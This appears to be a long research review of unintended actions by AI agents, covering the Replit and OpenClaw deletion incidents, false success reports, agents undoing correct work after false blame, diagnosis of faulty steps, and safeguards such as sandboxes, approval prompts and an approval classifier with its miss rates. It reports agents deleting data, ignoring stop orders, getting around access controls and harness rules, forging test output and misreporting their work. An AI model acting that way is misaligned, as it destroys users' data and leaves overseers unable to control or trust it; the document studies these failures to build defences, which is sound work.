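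After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation said a rollback included database changes, so the agent was wrong about a documented feature of its own product. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that if he had had more experience with such tools, "I would have challenged that". A user who took the agent at its word could have permanently lost recoverable data.

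Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from production databases and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

### Relying on a state that has changed

An assistant can also read a fact correctly but act on it after it has stopped being true. Suppose the assistant checks the shop's stock list at 10:00 and sees one replacement lamp, which a colleague sells at 10:05. At 10:10 the assistant promises the lamp to Dana, because the 10:00 reading is still in its context and nothing marks it as out of date.

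Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, measured how much an outdated record can affect a model. They had an agent work on a task in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, and froze the run once the agent had successfully changed something in the database. They then made four versions of the run, varying whether the context reported that the change had succeeded or failed and whether the database contained the change or was back in its earlier state. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from these versions in a total of 1,040 runs. The table shows how often they completed the whole task.

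| | Context reports success | Context reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change is in the database | 48.9% | 38.5% |
| The change is missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |

The 28.5% figure is for the stale case, in which the context records a success that no longer holds. The models did much better when the context correctly described the change as missing. The wording may explain part of this difference, because the failure message also stated that no data had changed, which is more explicit than a typical confirmation.

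The models didn't always rely on the record. When the record reported success but the change was missing, they repeated the original request in 53% of runs, compared with 10% when the change was there. When the record falsely reported failure in tasks where the change had already added a row to the database, Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs.

The researchers created these mismatches themselves, so the experiment shows how much a stale record hurts but not how often records go stale.

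### What compaction leaves out

Compaction can remove a user's limits on a task while leaving the task itself in place. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox, but not to act until she said so. The same approach had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction", she wrote in posts quoted by Willison (2026).

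The agent began to clear out the inbox. A screenshot Yue posted shows a command with a comment about trashing everything from before 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. Yue told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., but it continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer it was working on. How much it deleted is unclear. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes a mass deletion, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempted one.

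Compaction may explain why the agent started, but not why it continued after Yue sent new messages. The harness may have held those messages back until the agent finished its current task, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. Windows Central reports that the agent admitted to violating her instructions, but that admission also came after the fact.

A summary can also describe the agent's past mistakes in different ways or leave them out. Pakhomov and colleagues compared these options on a second benchmark, in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up the right value for each square. They took 319 unfinished runs in which the agent had entered a wrong value. They left the error in the grid, changed only the history, and had GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 continue. The table shows how many of the next two or three unfinished or wrong squares ended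 up correct.

| What the history contained | Correct squares |
|---|---|
| The original error | 50% |
| The error and a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The error and a note that named it and gave the right value | 66% |
| A false entry in which the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

The false entry contained the right answer, so a model that just copied values from its history should have done better with it than with the original error. Instead, performance was worse. This may be partly because a model doesn't go back to a square that its history marks as finished. But 4.1 of the 6.4 points lost came from other squares, and the researchers don't know why.

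The helpful note also had the advantages of arriving as a message from the user and saying that work remained. The researchers edited the histories themselves instead of testing a real compaction system. Still, the result is a good reason to write "the grid still holds the wrong value for Tuesday" in a summary, and not just "Tuesday is done".

### How often a success message is false

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured false success in 9,876 customer-service conversations from the tau2-bench benchmark. The agents ran on models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and another program played the customer. At the end of each conversation, the benchmark compared the database with what the task required.

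The agents failed in 1,730 conversations. Advani searched their closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" and "has been cancelled", and for admissions such as "unable" or a transfer to a human. The search classified 616 conversations as false successes, 753 as honest failures and 361 as unclear. Human labels agreed with the search in 91.5% of 200 conversations checked from the first two groups.

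A user who has just read a success message wants to know how likely it is to be false. If the agents also announced every true success, the answer is:

616 / (616 + 8,146) ≈ 7.0%

The same calculation gives very different results for the three kinds of service:

| Service | Conversations | Failures | Failures reported as success | Success messages that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 11% |
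| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 7.0% |

If all the unclear messages also counted as claims of success, the overall figure would rise to 10.7%.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently, for example by seeing whether a phone worked again. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent could change the records. Advani suggests that independent checks may reduce false success, but doesn't claim to have shown this, because only telecom had them and it produced just 15 false successes. Telecom tasks may also differ from the others in other ways.

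Models also differed widely. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. These models are about a year old, so the figures are a better guide to the pattern than to current rates. Advani also analysed older AppWorld runs with models such as GPT-4o, in which agents recorded success in 1,425 of 1,879 failures (76%). That rate is mainly of historical interest, but the agents recorded the outcome in a database field, so the result didn't depend on matching phrases.

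An agent can wrongly report success even when a tool's confirmation is correct. In the runs that Pakhomov and colleagues drew on for their grid experiment, agents declared 1,074 grids finished, but 393 of them (37%) contained a wrong value. The tool had correctly confirmed that the value was stored, but this did not show that the value was right.

### Why AI judges missed false successes

A company could have a second model, a judge, read each conversation and decide whether the agent finished the job. Advani tried this with five models and five prompts, and scored each judge by *AUROC*, the probability that it rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.64, and it did no better when Advani gave it the full task specification.

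Confident language seems to have raised the judges' ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated conversations with phrases like "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to complete than those in which the agent reported failure, regardless of the outcome. Hiding the closing message from Sonnet 4.5 raised its score only from 0.58 to 0.64.

A far simpler program did better than the judges. It counted words and word pairs in the closing message and weighted each one using labelled examples. It scored 0.85 on tasks it hadn't seen and took about a millisecond per conversation, compared with roughly four seconds for a judge. It probably did better because it had learned from real outcomes which phrases accompany failure, while the judges treated a message that sounded finished as evidence that the work was done.

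This advantage is limited because the program learned the vocabulary of a particular service. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its average score fell to 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new service, its score rose to between 0.79 and 0.83. The judges were also fairly old models, so a current judge might do better.

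Advani also reports that flagging the most suspicious 10% of conversations would catch 72% of false successes with a word-counting program but only 13% with the best judge. The comparison is unfair to the judge because nearly half the conversations in its test set were false successes, so flagging 10% of them could have caught at most about 21% of the false successes. The program's results are consistent with a set in which only about 7% of conversations were false successes. The program's 72% figure is still useful for planning human reviews, though half of the conversations it flagged were false alarms.

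### Believing in a mistake that never happened

An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and accept that it broke something when it didn't. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 365 tasks that test for this error. In each task, the agent starts with correct work or completes it itself, and then a message, file or other source falsely blames that work for a problem. The workspace contains evidence that the work is sound, but the agent can't reach the system holding the fact that would settle the matter. The best response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing information.

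In one task, a manager blames an approved security certificate setting for a website fault. There is no replacement certificate, so deleting the setting would leave the site without a secure connection. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this and deleted the setting anyway, while three other models kept it and asked for someone to check with the certificate provider.

The researchers measured damage by replaying later events, such as 60 attempts to connect to the website, and counting the failures. In Claude Code, the 14 models they tested damaged correct work in 12.5% to 60.1% of runs:

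| Model | Runs with damage |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 60.1% |

When accused, weaker models usually accepted the blame and then made the damaging change. Stronger models did damage less often, but when they did, they had often cited the evidence against the accusation first, as in about 59% of Opus 5's damaging runs. Accusations were especially effective when they appeared in the project's own instruction files. Agents accepted the blame and damaged the work in 39.7% of those runs.

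The researchers also conclude that agents protect work they have just finished less than they protect earlier work, though the results are mixed. When the work was new, agents resisted accusations by citing evidence 7 percentage points less often, but the average damage was slightly lower.

A written rule against undoing verified work without new, checkable evidence in the workspace reduced the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2% for two models across four harnesses. Software that blocked irreversible actions when the agent seemed to be giving in to an accusation reduced the share to 10.8%. But every accusation in the benchmark was false, and the deciding evidence was never in the workspace. The rule therefore effectively banned undoing anything, and an agent that ignored every accusation would have scored perfectly. The study doesn't show how often these measures would stop an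 agent from fixing a real mistake.

### Error or dishonesty?

In the ordinary sense, a lie requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false. Comparing a message with a database can show that the message is false, but not what the model believed. Such a comparison therefore can't settle whether Replit's agent was a liar, as Lemkin called it, even though a made-up test report looks like a lie.

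Under Advani's method, a false success is any failed task whose closing message claims success, so many false successes may accurately describe what the agent did. If the shop's assistant refunded the wrong payment and wrote "I have refunded 120 dollars", the message would count as a false success even though it described the action accurately.

The reasoning that a model writes before it answers gives somewhat better evidence. Advani examined the reasoning of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the model with the highest rate of false success, and found no plan to deceive the customer, but also no check of the database. The model concluded that the action should have worked, then told the customer that it had. This looks more like carelessness or wishful thinking than lying. However, this is only one model, and written reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer.

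The low rate in telecom fits both explanations. An honest but careless agent would make fewer false claims there because the customer can report that the phone still doesn't work, which puts the failure into the agent's context. An agent willing to deceive would also make fewer, because the customer would catch the lie.

To separate the two explanations better, researchers could give a fresh copy of the model the same context and ask it whether the database contains the refund, with no customer to satisfy. If the copy usually said no when the original had told the customer yes, the original probably had the information. If adding a line such as "no refund found" to the context stopped the false claims, a false belief would be the more likely cause. The first result wouldn't prove an intention to deceive, because a model can act against information it has even when there is no one to deceive.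 GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, stated the reasons to keep the certificate setting and then deleted it.

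## How is the cause of an unintended action found, and how common is each kind?

It is hard to tell whether a model believed its own report, but someone repairing the damage usually only needs to know which step went wrong and what led to it.

### Diagnosing one wrong refund

Suppose the shop's bookkeeper finds that Dana received 240 dollars for one broken lamp. The extra 120 dollars has at least four possible causes. Dana's email may have contained a hidden instruction to refund her twice. An employee may have requested the second refund for another customer, whose payment number looks almost the same. The assistant may have been trying out the refund tool while believing it was in test mode. Or it may have repeated a request after a timeout.

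To tell these apart, the bookkeeper needs the harness's log of every tool call, including the context at the time, and the payment service's own list of refunds.

| Suspected cause | Entry that would confirm it | Entry that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | The email's raw text asks for a second refund, and the assistant opened it before making the call | The assistant opened the email only after making the call |
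| Similar payment number | The employee's request concerns payment `ch_7F3`, but the call names `ch_7F2` | The request and the call concern the same payment |
| Test mode that was live | A message or note calls the refund a test, but the harness attached a live key | The employee asked for a real refund, and nothing in the context mentions a test |
| Repeat after a timeout | A timeout precedes the second call, and the service lists two refunds for one complaint | Neither record contains an earlier request for the same complaint |

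The bookkeeper has to read the raw text of the email because a hidden line may not show on screen. If the refund appears in Stripe's live records, the harness used a live key. The test-mode explanation then depends on whether anything led the assistant to treat the refund as a test.

Here is what the two records might contain, in shortened form:

```text
Harness log
14:02:11  read_email("m_0882")           -> "My lamp arrived broken..."
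14:02:15  find_payment("Dana Reyes")     -> ch_7F2, $400.00
14:02:19  create_refund("ch_7F2", 12000) -> timed out
14:02:52  list_refunds("ch_7F2")         -> none
14:02:55  create_refund("ch_7F2", 12000) -> re_31C, succeeded

Payment service
14:02:56  re_31C  ch_7F2  $120.00
14:03:49  re_31B  ch_7F2  $120.00
```

Both calls name the right payment. If the full email contains no instruction and the employee asked for a real refund, the repeated call is the only remaining explanation. The harness log ties `re_31C` to the second call, so `re_31B` must have come from the first request, which took effect 90 seconds late. Someone with only the harness log would see one timeout and one successful refund, and might conclude that Dana had received 120 dollars.

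### Why a confession is weak evidence

The bookkeeper could also ask the assistant what happened, but its answer may be wrong because the model has no separate memory of why it made a call. Like the PocketOS agent, it writes its explanation afterwards, from a context that now includes the complaint and the question. If asked "Why didn't you check before paying again?", it will most likely apologize for not checking, even though the log shows that it did.

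*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collects user reports about coding assistants, including several in which an assistant explained its own mistake. One agent excused a skipped step by claiming to have relied on "visual scanning", an ability it doesn't have. Another caused a crash and invented a history of changes to explain it, then later wrote, "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it." The model produced this confession in the same way as the invented history, although the confession sounds more honest. Only the project's real history could show what had changed.

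Agents also confess to mistakes they didn't make. Mao and colleagues found this when they falsely blamed agents for faults in correct work. A confession is still useful as a lead. For example, investigators knew what to look for in the request the PocketOS agent had sent because of its guess about a shared volume.

### Replaying a run with one change

The call log and the ledger show what happened but often not why. Even if Dana's email did contain a hidden instruction, the assistant might have issued the second refund without it. To find out, an investigator can restore the context from just before the call, connect a simulated payment service, and run the assistant 20 times with the hidden line and 20 times without it. If it pays twice in 18 of the runs with the line and one of the runs without it, the line was very probably a cause. Anthropic's replays of its hacking incidents used the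 same approach.

The unchanged runs matter because a model may act differently each time. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built this comparison into a benchmark in which agents handle refunds, recalls and stock in a simulated back office. Their software restores a failed run to the state before step t, replaces the agent's action aₜ with a new action a′, and lets the agent continue k times. The score is

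ρ(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

where Yⱼ is 1 if the j-th continuation completes the task and 0 if it fails. The second term is the success rate when the agent repeats its original action, so the score credits a change only with the success it adds. This correction is large. When the researchers restarted failed runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

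In one of these runs, an agent paid a customer compensation for late deliveries, but its email to the customer failed the final check. All five continuations succeeded with a replacement email, compared with one of five with the original. One model attributed the failure to a refund one step earlier and changed its amount. None of the five continuations succeeded with the changed amount, compared with three of five with the original amount.

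A replay can also differ from the original run in ways that are hard to see. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code from 71 failed AppWorld runs, without a model. Only 42 replays matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 matched. Most of the mismatches were in printed text, such as the expiry time of a login. When they compared only database changes and test results, 66 replays matched without the reset and 70 with it.

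But four runs printed the same output and got the same test result even though the data in the database differed. In another case, two reconstructions matched on every check, but when both then received the same request for a password-reset code, they gave the same reply and stored different data. So the shop should compare the simulated ledger as well as the replies. It also can't rewind the real payment service, and a simulated one may not reproduce the delay that caused the problem.

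### Where errors enter failed runs

The step that causes the damage may come long after the error behind it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking him up in the company chat. It then sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

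To find out how common this pattern is, the researchers studied failed runs from two public collections, Who&When and MAD, in which several agents work together on questions or programming tasks. They left out the seven longest records and worked through the rest in batches balanced by length until they reached their budget limit, which gave them 95 failed runs. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and filled in a form with 38 fields, such as where the error began and whether anything contradicted it.

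In the Who&When runs, the error typically occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through. In 42% of all 95 runs, an agent made the wrong decision despite having adequate information, and in 26% an agent invented a fact, a result or a check.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure became visible. Agents acted on this evidence in 7 runs. In 19, they acknowledged it but carried on. In one of these, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it.

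An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but only four responses removed part of the error and none removed all of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief. In the shop example, the agent would switch to a different refund tool while its context still wrongly recorded that Dana hadn't been paid.

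These results are worse than ordinary use would produce, because the sample contains only failed runs. If an agent had noticed the evidence and fully corrected the error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out. The study therefore shows that failed runs often contain a missed warning, but not how often agents miss warnings in general.

The runs were also fairly short. The largest group, 59 runs, had a median of 9 steps, and the next largest, 29 runs, had a median of 33. None of the 95 runs changed an outside system, so the study has no direct evidence about payments or deletions. The researchers haven't yet checked Claude's coding against human coders using the same form, but they compared it with existing human labels for 88 runs. In 59% of those, Claude placed the error within one step of the human label. Some disagreement is expected, because the labels mark the step whose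 correction would have made the run succeed, while Claude looked for the first step that went off course.

Wang and colleagues also found a cause that neither kind of label captures. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by a hand-built team of agents, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. They found these cases with a simple text search, so identifying them didn't depend on Claude's judgement. In 21 of the 25, the collection's labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the coordinator.

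### Can software find the faulty step?

Several tools try to identify the faulty step automatically. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model read the run, then trains a small network to rank the steps using the model's internal activity. *FALAT* (2026) searches backwards through the steps that depend on each other. The table shows how often each method picks the exact step that people labelled in Who&When.

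| Method | Automatically assembled teams | Hand-built team |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick the first step | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| ReCast, from Jin and colleagues | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| *FALAT* | 46.0% | 29.1% |

So the best tools are wrong more often than right, although disputed labels and runs stopped by the content filter account for part of the shortfall. The tools are more useful for making a shortlist of likely steps. On one part of another benchmark, TraceElephant, ReCast ranked the labelled step first in 36% of runs and among the top five in 78%.

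ReCast did far better on two other benchmarks, scoring 84.1% on AFTraj-2K and 91.4% on Who&When Pro. For each, it had trained on other runs from the same benchmark, so it may have learned patterns specific to that benchmark. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that Who&When Pro contains cues that reveal the answer, and that the mix of failures in AFTraj largely determines which method ranks first. These scores are therefore a poor guide to how the tool would do on the shop's logs.

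Some failures may not have a single faulty step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that only 11.1% of failures in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, have a decisive step that a replay can verify. When such steps are rare, the labelled step is nearly always the point where the agent gave up, so a program that always names the last step gets nearly every answer right.

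Canale and Soulis avoid labels by asking models for a correction and replaying the run to test it. They gave 13 models 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than repeating the original action did, with a 95% interval of 40 to 63. The ranking isn't reliable, because none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Every model failed to repair the same five runs. When GPT-6.1 Sol always had to choose the last step, its gain fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

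This is encouraging for routine mistakes, but the researchers kept only failures that the same agent usually repeated, and a wrong refund may happen once in thousands of requests. A correction can also work at a step after the original error. If an agent picks the wrong customer at step 5 and refunds that customer at step 40, changing the refund repairs the run but doesn't explain why the agent picked that customer.

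Another kind of tool checks each step against explicit rules. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes AgentRx, which has a model write conditions that a correct run should satisfy. It tests every step against those conditions and passes the results to a second model to judge. For the shop, one condition might be that each complaint leads to at most one refund. The check would flag Dana's second refund, but the bookkeeper would still need the service's records to learn that the first request had arrived late.

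### What incident collections count

Benchmarks use invented tasks, so researchers have also collected reports of failures in real work. Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 problem reports on GitHub about 13 coding models and assistants. Three language models reduced these to 789 candidates, and three people read them and confirmed 547 safety failures. The researchers also reviewed 185 academic papers to help build their categories. A report can fall into several of them, and these are the most important:

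| What the agent did | Reports | Share of the 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or limit | 221 | 40.4% |
| Permanently deleted data, code or system files without permission | 134 | 24.5% |
| Got around an access control | 100 | 18.3% |
| Lost track of the project's state or of earlier limits | 89 | 16.3% |
| Claimed without evidence to have done something | 86 | 15.7% |
| Forged evidence, such as test output | 53 | 9.7% |
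| Exposed passwords or other sensitive data | 44 | 8.0% |

The researchers rated 326 of the failures (60%) as high or critical in severity. More than 65% happened during bug fixing or while setting up and configuring software.

The categories mostly describe what the agent did, so they can't show how common each cause is. An agent may delete live files because it followed a link to the wrong folder, mistook a production system for a test copy, or relied on an outdated record, and all three would count as deletions. The study largely excludes injected instructions because it covers ordinary use without an attacker.

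Al Hasan and Biswas tried to code causes. The most common, in 244 reports, was a failure to give the user's limits enough priority. But they note that public reports rarely include a record of the run, which makes it hard to separate the model's errors from those of the harness, the software around it. They examined this distinction in just 15 reports, attributing nine to the model and six to the harness. Some of their examples of causes also rely on an agent's account of its own behavior, such as one that admitted to "taking shortcuts" by commenting out code.

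The security company Cyera has published a broader collection. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand. They count 344 verified cases, of which 188 involved no outside attacker. Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells products for controlling AI agents. *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (Cyera, 2026) belongs to a series promoting one of them, Agent Guardian.

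Deletion and destroyed code form the largest group, with 65 cases. The GitHub study also suggests that deletions are prominent among reported failures, though the two sources draw partly on the same public reports about Claude Code. Cyera's totals need caution because the three main categories add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and the report doesn't explain the difference. The report also states that PocketOS lost some data permanently, although the hosting company had apparently restored all of it a month before publication.

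### Why the counts don't give a rate

Suppose people run an assistant N times, a run goes wrong with probability p, and a failure has a probability q of being noticed, reported and included in a collection. The expected number of cases is then

R = N × p × q

The GitHub study collected 547 failures (R), but the number of runs (N) and the fraction of failures that reached the collection (q) are unknown. The failure rate per run (p) would be about 0.05% with 100 million runs and one failure in a hundred collected, but about 5% with 10 million runs and one in a thousand collected. Al Hasan and Biswas say their data can't show how likely a task is to fail. The large share of failures during bug fixing may only mean that people use coding assistants mostly to fix bugs.

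The growth in reported cases is also hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and then a sharp rise, which they link to the spread of coding agents. More use would produce more reports even if each run had become safer.

Some kinds of failure are also more likely to be reported than others, so even the proportion of reports for each kind may be misleading. A user notices a deleted database within minutes. In one case in the GitHub study, an assistant set up an oversized cloud database, and the developer found out only when a bill for 2,400 dollars arrived six months later. A duplicate refund of 120 dollars might never be noticed, and injected instructions may include an order to hide what the assistant did. If one deletion in ten were reported but only one duplicate payment in a thousand, equal numbers of reports would mean that duplicate payments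 were a hundred times as common as deletions.

Controlled tests have the opposite limitation, because the number of runs is known but researchers choose the conditions. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) made the first tool call fail in every run of one group of tests, with errors such as timeouts and rejected logins. This reduced accuracy by roughly 30% across 21 mostly small models. The test measures how well a model copes with a failed call, but the effect on ordinary work also depends on how often calls fail, which the shop would have to count in its own logs.

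## Which safeguards outside the model limit the damage?

A company can limit the damage from unintended actions without knowing which cause is most common. For example, a harness that rejects every refund above 200 dollars will block one whether the model requested it because of an injected instruction, a similar payment number or a timeout. CaMeL and the Rule of Two apply this idea to injected instructions. Other safeguards also cover ordinary mistakes, and the first of these applies before any person or classifier reviews the action.

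### Credentials that allow only a few operations

*Least privilege* is the security rule that a credential should permit no more than its job requires. The shop could give its assistant a key that can look up and refund payments but can't change prices or send money to a bank account. During testing, the assistant should have only a test key, so that it can't issue a real refund even if it is wrong about whether it is in test or live mode.

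Someone has to work out which permissions each job requires. In *GoEX*, an early design for software that carries out a model's actions, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) considered having a model choose them. This would work for any task, but a list that people draw up in advance gives stronger guarantees. The paper left open how best to combine the two.

Limiting a token to one environment protects against different mistakes than limiting the operations it can perform. A Railway token limited to staging can't delete a production volume. But the PocketOS token was for managing web addresses, and if those addresses belonged to the live service, it needed access to production. In that case, limiting it to one environment would have protected the production database only if the token also didn't allow deletion. This is why Crane asked for limits by operation as well as by environment.

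A narrow credential offers little protection if the agent can find a broader one. One agent in Anthropic's incident log hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Patil and colleagues suggest giving the model a dummy key so the real one never enters its context. Railway now offers a connection for agents that, according to Abdelwahab, uses short-lived tokens and stores none on the user's disk.

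Even a narrow credential leaves room for mistakes. A key that can only issue refunds can still refund the wrong customer. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than they were asked to do without exceeding their permissions. Narrow credentials also slow work down, because a task that needs a new permission has to wait until someone grants it.

### Isolating files and the network

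Harnesses often try to protect files with rules about tools and commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found two common ways around such rules. In 77 reports, the harness restricted its own file tools but not the command line. If the harness blocks its reading tool from opening a file, the agent can still print the file with the command `cat`. In 52 reports, the harness checked only the text of commands, not their effects. A filter that blocks `rm` doesn't stop a Python script from deleting a file with `os.remove`.

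A sandbox avoids this problem because it limits what a program can reach, however the agent words the command. Of the six major coding harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared, three left the sandbox off unless the user enabled it and one had none. The other two enabled it by default but offered to rerun failed commands outside it. The reason is that sandboxes also block legitimate work, such as running tests or building a project. Repeated offers to leave the sandbox lead users to switch it off.

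A sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it. Harm reached beyond the project folder in 42% of the cases where the researchers could tell how far it spread. Confining agents to that folder would not have helped in most of the other cases.

Isolation also fails if someone sets it up wrongly, as happened in Anthropic's hacking exercises. Anthropic admits it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, keep the keys for the model's service outside the sandbox, and verify the setup before every evaluation. In its own evaluations, a classifier also checks for unexpected internet access, blocks the call before it runs and ends the task.

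### Asking a person first

If the credential and the sandbox both allow an action, the harness can still ask the user to approve it. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. The company attributes this to *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them.

The approval rate alone doesn't show that any approval was wrong. If 97 of every 100 prompts are about harmless commands, a perfectly careful user will approve 97%. The safeguard's value depends on how users respond to the other three. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Their greater willingness to reject plans is only weak evidence that fatigue leads them to approve commands, because they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

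A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. Real users may be more careful, because the testers worked in an artificial environment and had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing the prompts with its own classifier.

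Requesting approval more often can make an assistant less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that requests approval five times in a session with one that does so hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer approves out of habit and may let a malicious one through. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), experienced users check fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often. This is another reason not to judge oversight by the approval rate. Using past approvals to predict what a user wants to allow is also risky, since *Let the Agent Do It?* found that people sometimes approve because they are tired or short of time.

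Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't help if the prompt leaves out the harmful action. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs `cargo build`, an ordinary command for building software, on a project with a malicious component. The prompt shows only the build command, not that the component's script will read the user's private key.

Many applications run tool calls without the user's approval. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, read the source code of 41 open-source applications and developer kits that connect models to MCP tools. By default, 32 of them had no approval step for an ordinary tool call. An MCP server can also send the user a question, but the user sees it only if the application passes it on. The researchers estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation, with a 95% interval of 82% to 95%.

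Some servers require a confirmation argument such as `confirm=true`, but the model can fill it in itself. Yao and colleagues tested this with a tool for deleting notes. The user asked for one old draft to be deleted, and the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete the tax records too. Even when the planted text didn't mention the argument, the models set it and deleted the records in 127 of 169 attempts. The test used five cheap models, one of which never tried to delete the records.

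### Auto mode

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with *auto mode*, in which a classifier makes most approval decisions. Reading files and editing files inside the project folder need no approval. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to connected tools, go to the classifier, which has two stages. The first is fast, outputs only yes or no, and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the action before deciding.

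The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Withholding these makes it hard for the agent, or for text planted in a web page, to manipulate the classifier into approving something, but it also prevents the classifier from checking some facts. For example, if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a search or made it up.

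Anthropic published these error rates when it introduced the feature:

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Attempts to leak data missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 10,000 real calls | 52 real actions | 1,000 synthetic attempts |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a run of 300 calls has about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Most false alarms do little harm, because the agent gets the reason for the block and tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness escalates to the user.

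The 17% miss rate represents about nine of 52 actions. If the 52 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a forced update that overwrites the project's history.

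Later tests gave miss rates below 17%, but they used different actions, so they don't show a steady improvement. In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that auto mode would have allowed. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

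Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so differences between their tasks may explain some of the gap.

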